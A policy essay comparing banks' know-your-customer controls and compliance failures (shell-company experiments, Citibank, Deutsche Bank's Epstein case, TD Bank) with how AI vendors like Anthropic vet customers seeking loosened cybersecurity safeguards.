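Know-your-customer checks begin with identification. International standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose rules most countries have written into law. According to *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), a bank checking a company needs its by-laws, its registered address, proof that it exists, and an identity document for its beneficial owner, the person who really controls it.

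In the next step, due diligence, staff record what the customer does, why it wants the account and what activity to expect, so that a colleague can later spot a payment that doesn't fit. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2020), a settlement with Deutsche Bank, lists the duties that follow: the bank must review each customer at intervals that match the risk, reassess the risk when it learns something new, and have criteria for ending a relationship.

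Banks give riskier customers enhanced due diligence, which can include asking for evidence of where their wealth came from and monitoring them more closely. A customer who deposits a large amount of cash hasn't necessarily broken the law, but the bank should ask more questions. FATF uses the term "risk-based approach" for matching scrutiny to risk.

Banks commonly assign these tasks to "three lines". The last column of the table gives rough equivalents at an AI vendor.

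| Line | Who is in it | What they do about a new client | Nearest equivalent at an AI vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First: the business | Relationship managers and the executives above them | Find the client, collect documents, propose a risk rating | Account team and sales management |
| Second: compliance | Anti-money-laundering officers | Set the rules, review risky clients, investigate alerts | Safeguards or trust team |
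| Third: internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Check samples of the work of both the business and compliance | None in the procedures described above |

A bank's relationship manager has the same job as an account executive. Banks differ in what they let these managers approve. Often a manager can take on an ordinary client once the standard checks find no problems, while a risky client needs approval from someone more senior. For foreign politicians and their families, FATF's standard requires senior management to approve the relationship. But the senior executive who approves it may not be independent, because they may run the division that will earn the client's fees.

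### Asking for an anonymous company

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the identification step by asking for untraceable shell companies, which international rules prohibit. A shell company has no real business of its own but can hold bank accounts and property. Most are legal, but one that can't be traced to its owner is very useful for laundering money. The firms that set up these companies, called corporate service providers, are supposed to collect proof of the customer's identity.

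The researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, 1,785 of them in the United States. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed.

Providers received randomly assigned versions of the email. The low-risk customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned FATF's rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

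Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for the certified photo identification that the rules require, and 22% asked for no identification at all. The next table gives results as a share of all approaches, with most US providers in a separate sample.

| Sample and customer | Approaches | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted some ID | Wanted no ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
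| International, low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| International, corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| International, terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| US, low risk | 829 | 72.6% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 11.1% |
| US, corruption risk | 533 | 78.2% | 9.8% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| US, terrorism risk | 557 | 82.2% | 9.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

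Findley and colleagues are a little too harsh in concluding that providers were "remarkably insensitive" to obvious risks of corruption, and only somewhat more careful about terrorism. In the international sample, 55% of providers answered the low-risk customer and 42% answered the terrorism-risk one. Because the emails were assigned at random, the customer's profile must explain most of that gap, so nearly a quarter of the providers who would otherwise have answered did not.

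But providers who did answer were not noticeably more thorough with risky customers. In the international sample, 34% of those who replied to the low-risk customer wanted certified identification, compared with 33% for the corruption-risk customer and 37% for the terrorism-risk one. The comparison is imperfect because the more careful providers may have ignored the alarming emails. Still, providers mostly seem to have responded to risk by avoiding the customer, and rarely by checking more carefully.

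The evidence on money is weaker than the study's summary suggests. When the customer offered to pay extra, the share of providers who wanted certified identification fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. But the share who wanted no identification at all also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, although that change was not statistically significant. If providers had simply been willing to drop checks for money, the second share should have risen.

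Reminding providers of FATF's rules made no clear difference, so ignorance of the rules was probably not the main problem. But mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut the share of US providers offering an anonymous company from 11.1% to 7.6%.

Supervision seems to matter more than the wording of the rules. To get an anonymous company, a customer would have had to approach about eight providers in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure to reform. The US does not regulate these providers, but in several countries that do, they asked for identification almost every time. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared FATF's official grades for national rules with the behaviour of 1,639 firms in 176 countries. For two of the three rules examined, a country's grade predicted virtually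 nothing about how its firms behaved, and for the third it explained less than 4% of the variation.

Ten years later, there was no sign of improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports on a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020 and 2021. Approaches led to an offer without identification 10% of the time, up from 8.7%, and providers wanted certified documents 5.6% of the time, down from 9.7%. The two rounds used different lists of providers, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real.

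### Asking banks for an account

Many providers are tiny and unregulated, so their failures are weak evidence about organisations with a compliance department. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman therefore approached the world's internationally connected banks. According to the working paper, false statements to a bank can be a crime, so the team set up real companies, all owned by one of the researchers. They told the banks nothing untrue, but did not mention that the emails were part of a study.

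They contacted about 5,000 banks, three times each, with at least three months between approaches, for a total of 15,563 emails. They also wrote to roughly 7,000 intermediary firms that help customers open accounts. Each email came from a consultancy that wanted an account for international transfers, and asked about the cost, the time it would take and the documents required. Three things varied at random:

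- **Country.** Companies from Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. Others came from Britain and the US, from the tax havens of the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles, and from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, which signalled corruption. A trust and a company still in formation in Pakistan signalled a risk of terrorist financing.
- **Wording.** Half the emails had no extra text. The rest contained one or more of five additions, which mentioned international standards, the norm of following them, penalties, enforcement by the local central bank, or the owner's insistence on secrecy.
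- **Money.** The company's stated business was more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

Banks replied to 22.7% of the emails, about what the researchers expected, because roughly 75% of banks had ignored a harmless inquiry before the experiment. When the researchers telephoned 95 of those silent banks, more than three-quarters were unreachable, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk.

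Only the two most alarming signals, secrecy and Pakistan, made banks clearly more likely to refuse. Banks were less likely to reply to companies from any of the other countries than to those from Australia and New Zealand. But they otherwise treated companies from Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea much like the low-risk ones, and they were less likely to ask companies from tax havens for the owner's identification. The intermediaries reacted even less than the banks did.

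Findley and colleagues had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected many more and much larger differences. In the working paper, Findley, Nielson and Sharman call banks remarkably insensitive to risk. *Replication Data for*, the article they later published, describes banks as moderately responsive to risk, with small effects. Both versions report that the amount of money made no significant difference.

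### Greed or routine?

A company with $30 million in business did not receive more replies or offers than one with $500,000, as it should have if banks took on dubious customers out of greed. It also did not face fewer awkward questions, which greed might have led to as well. Assuming an even split, about 5,200 emails mentioned each amount. With a reply rate near 23%, the experiment would probably have detected a difference in replies of more than about 2.5 percentage points. The money could have had a larger effect on rarer outcomes, such as offers without identification, where the experiment was less precise.

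Findley and colleagues favour the explanation that large organisations handle recurring tasks with "scripts", standard responses that staff apply to everyone. A script can include a request for a passport, but it is much harder to write one that sets out how worried an employee should be about a particular company. About a third of the banks and intermediaries that asked for identity documents did not specify that these had to be the owner's, so a representative's passport might have been enough. The researchers say only that their results "may be consistent with" this explanation, and they did not observe bank staff following scripts.

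Another possible reason is that nobody at the bank had anything to gain. An employee who answers a general inbox probably earns no bonus for opening the account, whereas a relationship manager who brings in a lucrative client may well earn one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that banks don't automatically relax their checks for money, but weak evidence about what happens when an employee wants the client.

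The emails also tested only the first step of opening an account. A bank that offered an account without mentioning the owner's passport might have asked for it later, and a bank that followed the rules by email might have missed a forged passport.

Reviews can fail through routine or through greed, and AI vendors need a different remedy for each. Taking commissions out of the decision would not help if a reviewer only runs the same identity check on every applicant. That check could establish that a penetration-testing firm exists and employs the applicant, but not whose systems the firm plans to attack.

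Knowing customers personally does not reliably stop bank staff from treating checks as routine either. Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by Britain's financial regulator, which found that more than half of the banks had failed to carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some banks explained that the customers were "very nice" or "from a respectable family".

### Citibank's private clients

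Private banks serve wealthy people through relationship managers who may know them for years. According to WealthBriefingAsia, people in the industry generally thought until 1999 that this personal contact removed the risk of money laundering. The same reasoning supports giving account teams a role in adjusting AI safeguards.

A US Senate investigation that November found otherwise. It focused on Citibank, whose private clients included Raúl Salinas, the brother of Mexico's former president; Omar Bongo, the president of Gabon; Asif Ali Zardari, the husband of Pakistan's former prime minister; and sons of Sani Abacha, Nigeria's late military ruler. The investigators found that private bankers often did too little due diligence, even after managers sent memos threatening to take away their bonuses.

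The exhibits in the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Private Banking and Money Laundering* (2000) indicate how long this went on. Citibank opened an account for Salinas in 1992, and a business letter that June projected that it would grow to $15–20 million. In December 1993, a senior executive sent a memo setting deadlines and reviews for client profiles, which recorded who each client was and where the money came from. The bank reviewed the Mexico team's profiles the next month, and executives were still writing memos about profiles in 1996. In 1997, a review dealt with know-your-customer deficiencies in the Abacha sons' profile.

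Citibank's managers had evidently noticed the problem and kept raising it. Two more exhibits, about the origin of Salinas's wealth and the decision to accept him as a client, date from the first three days of March 1995, just after Mexican police arrested him and almost three years after he became a client. The threat to bonuses may have failed because a banker who lost a client over an incomplete profile would have lost more. Such a threat also fails if managers never carry it out.

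### Deutsche Bank and Jeffrey Epstein

At Deutsche Bank, compliance staff were a separate group with the power to object, and one of them objected in the case of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Epstein had served 13 months in jail in Florida after pleading guilty to two prostitution charges, one involving a minor. The New York State Department of Financial Services traced the bank's relationship with him from the first sales pitch.

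A relationship manager who had worked on Epstein's accounts at another bank joined Deutsche Bank in November 2012 and soon proposed him as a client. In April 2013, the manager sent two executives a memo disclosing Epstein's conviction and 17 out-of-court settlements. In the covering email, the manager estimated that Epstein would bring in $100–300 million and generate $2–4 million a year in revenue. Unlike the sales staff at Cadence, who hid bad news, the manager disclosed it, and the executives went ahead knowing about it.

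On 5 May, one of them, the co-head of wealth management for the Americas, replied that he had spoken to the region's head of anti-money-laundering compliance and its general counsel. He said neither thought Epstein needed a review by the committee on reputational risk. The bank has no other record of this conversation. A compliance officer then cleared Epstein based on the email, apparently without speaking to any of the three.

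The bank relied on the same email in later checks on Epstein. In October 2013, a compliance officer noticed that a beneficiary of a new Epstein trust was an alleged co-conspirator in his crimes. A junior member of the relationship team replied that she had never stood trial, and the bank cleared the alert by citing the earlier email. Epstein later sent more than 120 wires, totaling $2.65 million, to the trust's beneficiaries.

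In January 2015, another compliance officer found new press allegations and a court ruling that might reopen Epstein's case. A more senior officer initially responded by attaching the email. The first officer objected that it was "not a direct approval" by compliance or legal, but a statement by someone in the business about what those departments had supposedly said. Because of this objection, the question went to the committee, 20 months after the email.

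Before the meeting, the executive and the relationship manager visited Epstein at home and asked him whether the allegations were true. His answer seemed to satisfy the executive, and the bank has no record of any other check. The committee kept no minutes, although the bank's rules required them. A member told the executive afterwards that the committee was "comfortable with things continuing", and that another member had "noted a number of sizable deals recently".

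The committee set conditions, including that the business watch for unusual transactions. But not everyone on the relationship team heard about them, and the team carried on as before. The bank had rated Epstein high-risk from the start, so it monitored him more closely, though not for the specific risks he posed. It ended the relationship only in December 2018, after more bad publicity.

The business side controlled what compliance knew at each important point. It reported what compliance supposedly thought, answered the question about the trust and interviewed the client. An AI vendor would be in the same position if an account executive could write in a customer's file that the safeguards team had no objection. A reviewer could prevent this by accepting an approval only directly from the person who gave it.

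New York fined Deutsche Bank $150 million for its dealings with Epstein and two foreign banks. The state's financial regulator said the bank had failed to monitor customers it had itself rated high-risk (Axios, *Deutsche Bank pays New York $150 million for dealings with Jeffrey Epstein*, 2020). *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase* (Berthelsen, 2020) reports that another bank had already dropped all three customers. An AI vendor could easily require applicants to disclose whether another vendor has refused or withdrawn an adjustment, though it would need some way to check the answer.

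The bank admitted that it was wrong to accept Epstein as a client and said it had spent almost $1 billion on better controls (Los Angeles Times, 2020). Three years later, the Federal Reserve fined it another $186 million. Of this, $140 million was for violating orders from 2015 and 2017, and the rest concerned its relationship with Danske Bank's Estonian business (Willkie, 2023). The new order also required it to give compliance enough money, staff and management.

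### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank had compliance staff and auditors, but its executives did not give them enough resources. In October 2024, the Canadian bank's US business pleaded guilty to failures in its anti-money-laundering program and to conspiracy to launder money, with penalties of about $3 billion. According to the US Department of Justice, executives insisted that the compliance budget not grow from year to year, even as profits and risks rose. Staff called this the "flat cost paradigm".

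The bank excluded domestic electronic transfers, most cheques and other categories of transactions from its automated monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, it did not monitor about 92% of its transactions by volume, or roughly $18 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and the leader of one gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

Internal audit, the third line of defense, did its job by repeatedly warning about the monitoring, and federal regulators had warned about it too. But the executives who received the warnings also controlled the budget, and the monitoring barely changed for years.

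The transactions never reached a compliance officer, so no relationship manager had to overrule anyone. An AI vendor could make the same mistake unintentionally. If applications for looser safeguards grow tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, either customers wait longer or each application gets a tenth of the attention. Anthropic has warned that its Red Team reviews are running late, so outsiders can at least see the delay. If reviewers instead sped up by no longer reading the evidence, customers and sales staff would be pleased, and nobody outside would know why the reviews were faster.

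### What a separate compliance function has and has not fixed

It is hard to say how much compliance departments reduce money laundering. Almost every large bank has one, so there is no good comparison group. Enforcement cases cover only the failures, as they do in export control. The experiments are more representative, but they compare types of customer rather than banks with and without a separate compliance department.

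At Deutsche Bank, separating compliance from sales meant that someone without a stake in the client read the file, and the officer who challenged the email got the case to a committee. The relationship manager probably would not have done that. New York's regulator could also use the bank's emails to work out years later who had approved what, which would have been harder if the sales team had made the whole decision in conversation.

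But getting a case to a committee did not change the outcome. The committee relied on the executive who wanted the client, and at least one member had the client's recent deals in mind. Separating the reviewer's job from sales is not enough if the reviewer gets the facts from sales, or if the people who can overrule the reviewer are responsible for revenue. The earlier loan officer experiments show that pay affects approvals, but nothing in New York's account suggests that Deutsche Bank's compliance officers earned anything from Epstein's business. They deferred to senior colleagues, or to an email that seemed to give those colleagues' views.

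Separation also does little to prevent false denials, and may cause more of them. Regulators fine banks for taking on criminals but seldom for rejecting honest customers, so compliance staff have a reason to refuse anyone who looks difficult. In the bank experiment, emails that involved Pakistan or secrecy drew more refusals but no sign of closer checks, even though the company behind every email was lawful and belonged to a professor. A reviewer at an AI vendor who earns nothing from the sale and expects blame only for approving the wrong customer could likewise refuse an honest security firm in Pakistan that applied for looser safeguards.

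## Published criteria in place of account judgement

Published criteria are written conditions and evidence requirements that applicants can read before they apply and that auditors can later check decisions against. If a vendor never writes down how much evidence is enough, a reviewer can refuse an honest firm out of nervousness or approve a dubious one out of sympathy without breaking a rule.

Published criteria help applicants most directly. In September 2026, van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, described applying to the program as an individual security researcher after Anthropic's safeguards interrupted a coding session. Anthropic asked for photo identification, answers about the intended use and some publicly checkable evidence. Van de Meer offered a blog and some public profiles, a reasonable guess at what would suffice. Anthropic now warns applicants that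 a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Criteria also let a company check its reviewers against each other. If two reviewers given the same file disagree about whether the firm is at least a year old and employs two certified testers, either one of them has misread the file or the rule is unclear, and the company can find out which. It can't do this when two account executives disagree about whether a customer seems trustworthy, because nobody can show that either is wrong.

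Departures from a written rule are also easier to find. If a reviewer approves an eight-month-old firm under a rule requiring firms to be at least a year old, an auditor can search the files for every similar case, provided the vendor keeps them. However, an impostor can learn from published criteria which documents to forge.

### Anthropic's criteria in December 2026

Of the access routes described above, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has the most detailed published criteria. They are recent. In July, Anthropic offered a single level of access, listed no acceptable evidence and sent some customers to a sales representative. By December, Anthropic had three tiers:

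| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
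| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence beyond identity and a description of the work | None listed | Proof of testing work | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, keys replaced weekly, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
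| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None, because the US government takes part |

No tier allows denial-of-service attacks, extortion or the mass destruction of data. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants verifying as individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that Persona, which OpenAI also uses, holds this identity data, but Anthropic can consult it for appeals.

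Most of the detail concerns Red Team Access, where the evidence depends on the type of applicant. It can include a CVE credit, which names someone in a public catalogue as the finder of a vulnerability, or accreditation from a body such as CREST, which assesses security-testing firms.

| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
| --- | --- |
| Testing firm | One of: a recent CVE credit, a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an association of incident-response teams), or authority to issue CVE numbers |
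| Smaller testing firm with none of those | All of: registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two testers with offensive-security certificates; and a redacted contract, redacted test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
| In-house team | Proof of a security program, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for 12 months; the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test; and certificates, public work or a redacted report |
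| Government team | The same as an in-house team, without proof of a security program |

Approval at any tier covers work on the organisation's own systems and its independent bug bounty research, but not work for clients. A firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval, usually for what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), is that misuse is most likely when someone can prompt the model directly, and much less likely when they receive only a specific output, such as a patch.

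Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days. They can't edit an application once they have sent it, but they can download a copy.

### What an outsider could check

An outsider could verify some of these conditions in an afternoon, and others not at all:

| Condition | How an outsider could check it |
| --- | --- |
| Age of the business, accreditation, FIRST membership, CVE credit | Look in a public register |
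| Testers' certificates, redacted reports, contracts | Ask the applicant or the issuer for documents |
| Background checks, network limits, advance approval of each test | Inspect the applicant |
| Whether the team's core work is offensive, and whether its description is convincing | Nobody outside Anthropic can, because Anthropic decides |

Anthropic also keeps discretion over the result. It says matching a row in the evidence list "doesn't guarantee approval", and it doesn't say whether a reviewer may approve someone who matches no row. After approval, it can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

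In October, Anthropic published more of its reasons for refusing organisations. Besides the nature of an organisation's work and the customers it served, Anthropic considered the legal environment it operated in and the risk that someone would divert the model's capabilities or could compel the organisation to give access. An honest firm in a country that raises these concerns can't resolve them with a better certificate. By December, Anthropic had made its evidence requirements more public but had removed this list from the program's help page, although it presumably still considers the same things.

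Some conditions may also be unwritten. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, described the Defense tier as open to researchers "with a record of reported vulnerabilities", but Anthropic's December requirements for that tier do not include such a record. Reuters may have been describing the intended users, or reviewers may look for a record without saying so.

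An outsider can check whether a firm met a published condition, but not whether Anthropic applied its conditions consistently, because Anthropic doesn't publish its decisions. Applicants do have some records. The September approval notice that one customer posted includes a reference number and identifies the account it covers, so a customer could show an auditor both the application and the result.

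### Managers who overrule a test

The best evidence for using rules instead of judgement comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that began using an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

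New employees stayed about 25% longer after a firm introduced the test. This mattered to the firms because half of the departures they recorded came within 99 days of hiring, after several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then examined exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Employees left 6% to 7% sooner when their managers' exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher. If managers had made exceptions because they learned something useful in interviews, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

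Some of the applicants whom managers passed over were hired at the same place a month or more later, which allows a second test. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, which could be chance. The researchers had output per hour for about a quarter of employees and found no sign that the exceptions were more productive.

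Hoffman and colleagues did not assign discretion at random. They also could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down, although the results held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. They caution that private judgement may be worth more in skilled work, and cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that CVs and other measures had missed. Reviewing a penetration-testing firm is probably closer to reviewing those proposals than to hiring for a call centre.

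The bigger difference is that the hiring test's makers had matched thousands of workers' answers to their later performance, so they knew which answers predicted success. A vendor can't do the same because misuse of AI models is too rare, and Anthropic does not say how it chose its conditions. A CVE credit or a hacking certificate mainly demonstrates skill, which a criminal may also have. The hiring study is good evidence for following a rule that predicts the outcome, but it doesn't show whether a vendor's rule predicts misuse.

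### Loan officers who retried until the computer agreed

A good rule can still fail if the person supplying the facts has a stake in the result. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. A computer rated each application from 1, the safest, to 24, using only hard information, and rejected anything worse than a cut-off. Loan officers could not overrule it, but they entered much of the data and could change it and request a new rating. Their bonuses, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on whether borrowers defaulted.

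Officers requested an average of 1.83 ratings per application, but far more when the first attempt narrowly failed. When the cut-off was 14, applications that first scored 14 averaged 2.09 attempts, while those that narrowly failed with a 15 averaged 3.23. After the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 in January 2009, the jump occurred between 11 and 12 instead, from 1.93 attempts to 2.76.

One officer entered a customer's liabilities as €23,000, and the computer rejected the loan. The officer cut them to €10,000 and added €50 to the monthly income, which was enough to pass. The officer then changed the liabilities to €19,000, got another rejection, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

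The defaults suggest that officers were cheating and not only correcting mistakes. Among loans that passed exactly at the new cut-off, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of the rest. Away from the cut-off, where officers had less reason to cheat, extra attempts made no significant difference to defaults. Quick retries and reductions in liabilities were particularly bad signs. An officer needed documents to add income, but could reduce a customer's recorded debts by leaving some out.

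The bank's official systems kept only the final attempt. Berg and colleagues could reconstruct the earlier ones because a little-used risk system had saved them without most officers knowing. The later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that this behaviour reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

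The two studies' findings are compatible. Job applicants took the hiring test themselves, so managers could ignore a rating but not change it, whereas the loan officers could change the data behind their ratings. A vendor should therefore take as much evidence as it can from sources that neither the applicant nor the account team controls. Anthropic tells applicants to link to registers and issuers' pages where possible, and to upload the full document if there is no public link.

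Letting firms reapply creates a similar opening. An honest firm may need to reapply when it has found a missing certificate, but a dishonest one can reapply with a better story. If a false application has a 10% chance of getting through and each reviewer starts afresh, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 41%. A seven-day wait slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Showing reviewers every earlier application would do more, because they could ask why the firm's clients or staff had changed since last week. Anthropic does not say whether its reviewers see earlier applications.

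### Other ways criteria fail

Security controls depend heavily on self-attestation, where applicants state that they comply. Software can replace some of these statements. In Anthropic's developer Console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, so a customer can't just promise to turn off access keys. Background checks are harder to verify, and a firm could falsely claim to have done them.

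When applicants can choose one item of evidence from a list, the requirement is only as strict as the item that is easiest to fake, which is the one reviewers find hardest to check. A redacted test report, for example, leaves out the client's name, which a reviewer would need to confirm that the test took place. A smaller firm may submit a client reference instead, but an impostor will choose the report.

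Applicants can also borrow genuine credentials. Two certified testers might lend their names to a firm for a fee, and the issuer's page would confirm the certificates without showing where the testers work. Anthropic limits the damage by allowing Red Team customers to add only people on the team named in the application. A reviewer could also ask each tester to confirm that they work for the firm.

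Criteria can favour established firms even when they don't mention spending. Anthropic lets smaller testing firms offer other evidence, but offers no equivalent to a young company's in-house team, which may have no annual report, audit certificate or bug bounty that has run for a year. Independent testers are also worse off than before. When van de Meer applied, there was a single access level, and it covered basic penetration testing. Individuals can now apply only for Defense Access, which does not include it. An independent tester who registers a company could still qualify for Red Team Access with one CVE credit in the company's name, but without a credit would need a second certified tester.

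Rules also become outdated as models improve. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that each tier would include new models as they appeared, and Claude Mythos 5.2 has since been added. An approval based on one model's abilities therefore extends to stronger ones. If a new model made misuse ten times as damaging and the benefit stayed the same, the cut-off in the earlier example would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. A customer with a 0.1% chance of misuse would then no longer be acceptable, even though their behaviour had not changed.

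Frequent revision causes its own problems. Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days in July and seven in October, and now has a different target for each tier. Its current instructions are also inconsistent. Red Team applicants must attest that they replace access keys every seven days, but they must turn keys off to use the tier in the Console. A vendor that revises its rules this often needs to record which version it applied to each decision, or nobody will be able to compare decisions made a few months apart.

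Exceptions can become routine. A reviewer who waives a one-year minimum age for an impressive ten-month-old firm may be right, but the next applicant will ask for the same treatment, perhaps through an account executive who remembers the first case. Vendors could require a written reason for each exception and track how many each reviewer grants. If the same reason recurs, the rule probably needs changing.

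A vendor can count its exceptions more easily than it can judge whether granting them was a good decision. If a vendor expects one case of misuse per 300 ordinary approvals and grants 300 exceptions that are no riskier, it would still see three or more cases about 8% of the time by chance. The vendor would learn more from signs that appear sooner, such as how often the evidence behind an exception turned out to be false.

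### One request, handled both ways

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm has six employees and registered two years ago. It has no accreditation, CVE credit or FIRST membership. Two of its testers hold recognised certificates, its website describes its services, and it has a redacted report from a test in the spring. It spends $800 a month on AI and wants a model to write working exploits for authorised tests of clients' systems.

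When account judgement decides, the result depends on whom the firm knows. A vendor with an eligibility rule like Microsoft's would refuse the firm before considering its work, because the firm would have no account team. But suppose the founder used to be the security manager at a large customer and knows one of the vendor's account executives. The executive asks some sensible questions, likes the answers and tells the reviewer that the firm is sound, and the reviewer approves it.

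Under Anthropic's criteria, the firm meets all four conditions for a smaller testing firm. It would also have to attest to the Red Team controls, which could be a problem if its testers use their own laptops. If it can attest to them, it will probably get Defense Access first and Red Team Access some weeks later. To use the model on clients' systems, it must then apply again, explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to answer this second application in about a week.

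| | No account team | Helpful account executive | Published criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Refused | Approved | Probably approved, in two stages |
| Likely wait | Up to two weeks | A few days | Three weeks or more |
| Reason on file | The firm's account status | The executive's opinion | Registration date, certificates, test report, attested controls |
| What the firm could do about a refusal | Spend more, or find a contact | Ask the executive to try again | Supply what is missing and reapply after seven days |
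| What an auditor could test | Whether the firm had an account team | Whether the executive wrote the email | Whether each document is genuine and meets its condition |

The executive's route is the fastest, and for this firm it gives the right answer. The two routes would differ if one of the certified testers left before the firm applied. The account executive might never hear about the departure, whereas the firm would fail Anthropic's test for a definite reason and could then hire a replacement or pay for another employee to take the exam.

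Like the honest firm, an impostor would meet all four conditions on paper if it had registered a company 13 months ago, put up a website, paid two certified testers for the use of their names and written a fake report. An account executive might expose it by asking to speak to the client in the report, but one who wanted the sale might not ask. The vendor could get the same protection without relying on the executive by requiring a client reference from every smaller firm, finding the client's number independently and having the reviewer call.

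## Review by people who do not profit from the sale

Someone still has to apply published criteria, and that person can be closer to the sale or further from it. The table lists four arrangements, starting with the closest. AI companies publish little about their own arrangements, so the table describes how each type usually works.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who appoints the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Who can overrule |
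| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate internal team with a veto | The vendor | The vendor's managers | The application, the account team's notes and the vendor's own records | Senior executives |
| Internal audit of past approvals | The vendor | Ideally the board | Finished files and what customers did afterwards | Nobody can change the findings, but managers can ignore them |
| Outside assessor | The vendor, the applicant or a shared fund | Usually whoever pays | What the vendor and the applicant hand over | The vendor, unless it has agreed to be bound |
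| Government body | Taxpayers | Elected officials and their appointees | The application and perhaps intelligence reports | Political superiors and, in principle, the courts |

Microsoft's gating team and Anthropic's safeguards team seem to be internal teams of the first kind. Reviewers who earn nothing from a customer face one less source of pressure, but they may still get all their facts from someone who does earn from that customer, as banks' compliance departments found.

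### A second approver at a bank

The best evidence on an internal veto comes from *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014), which examines 76,372 mortgage applications to a major European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank paid loan officers based on loan volume and paid risk managers a fixed salary. When too many loans defaulted, people at the bank blamed the risk managers.

Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves. The riskier ones, about 11% of the total, went to a risk manager for the final decision. The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the documents the loan officer had collected and asked the officer questions by email or telephone.

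Berg compared loans on either side of the cutoff for needing a risk manager's approval, because risk managers saw only the riskier applications and comparing all their loans with all the others would be misleading. From May 2009, applicants who wanted to borrow 90% to 100% of a property's value needed this approval if the bank's computer rated them 6 or worse, on a scale where 1 is safest. Among these large loans, 4.4% of those to applicants rated 5 defaulted within two years, compared with 2.5% of those to applicants rated 6. The applicants rated 6 looked slightly riskier on paper but defaulted less often, apparently because a second person had checked their applications.

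In May 2009, the bank changed the cutoff for requiring a second approver. Defaults then fell sharply among the kinds of loan that newly required one, but not among the others. Berg estimates that involving a risk manager cut the default rate by more than half. Loan officers might have adjusted applicants' figures to avoid the second approver, so Berg repeated the analysis using the figures officers first entered and got similar results.

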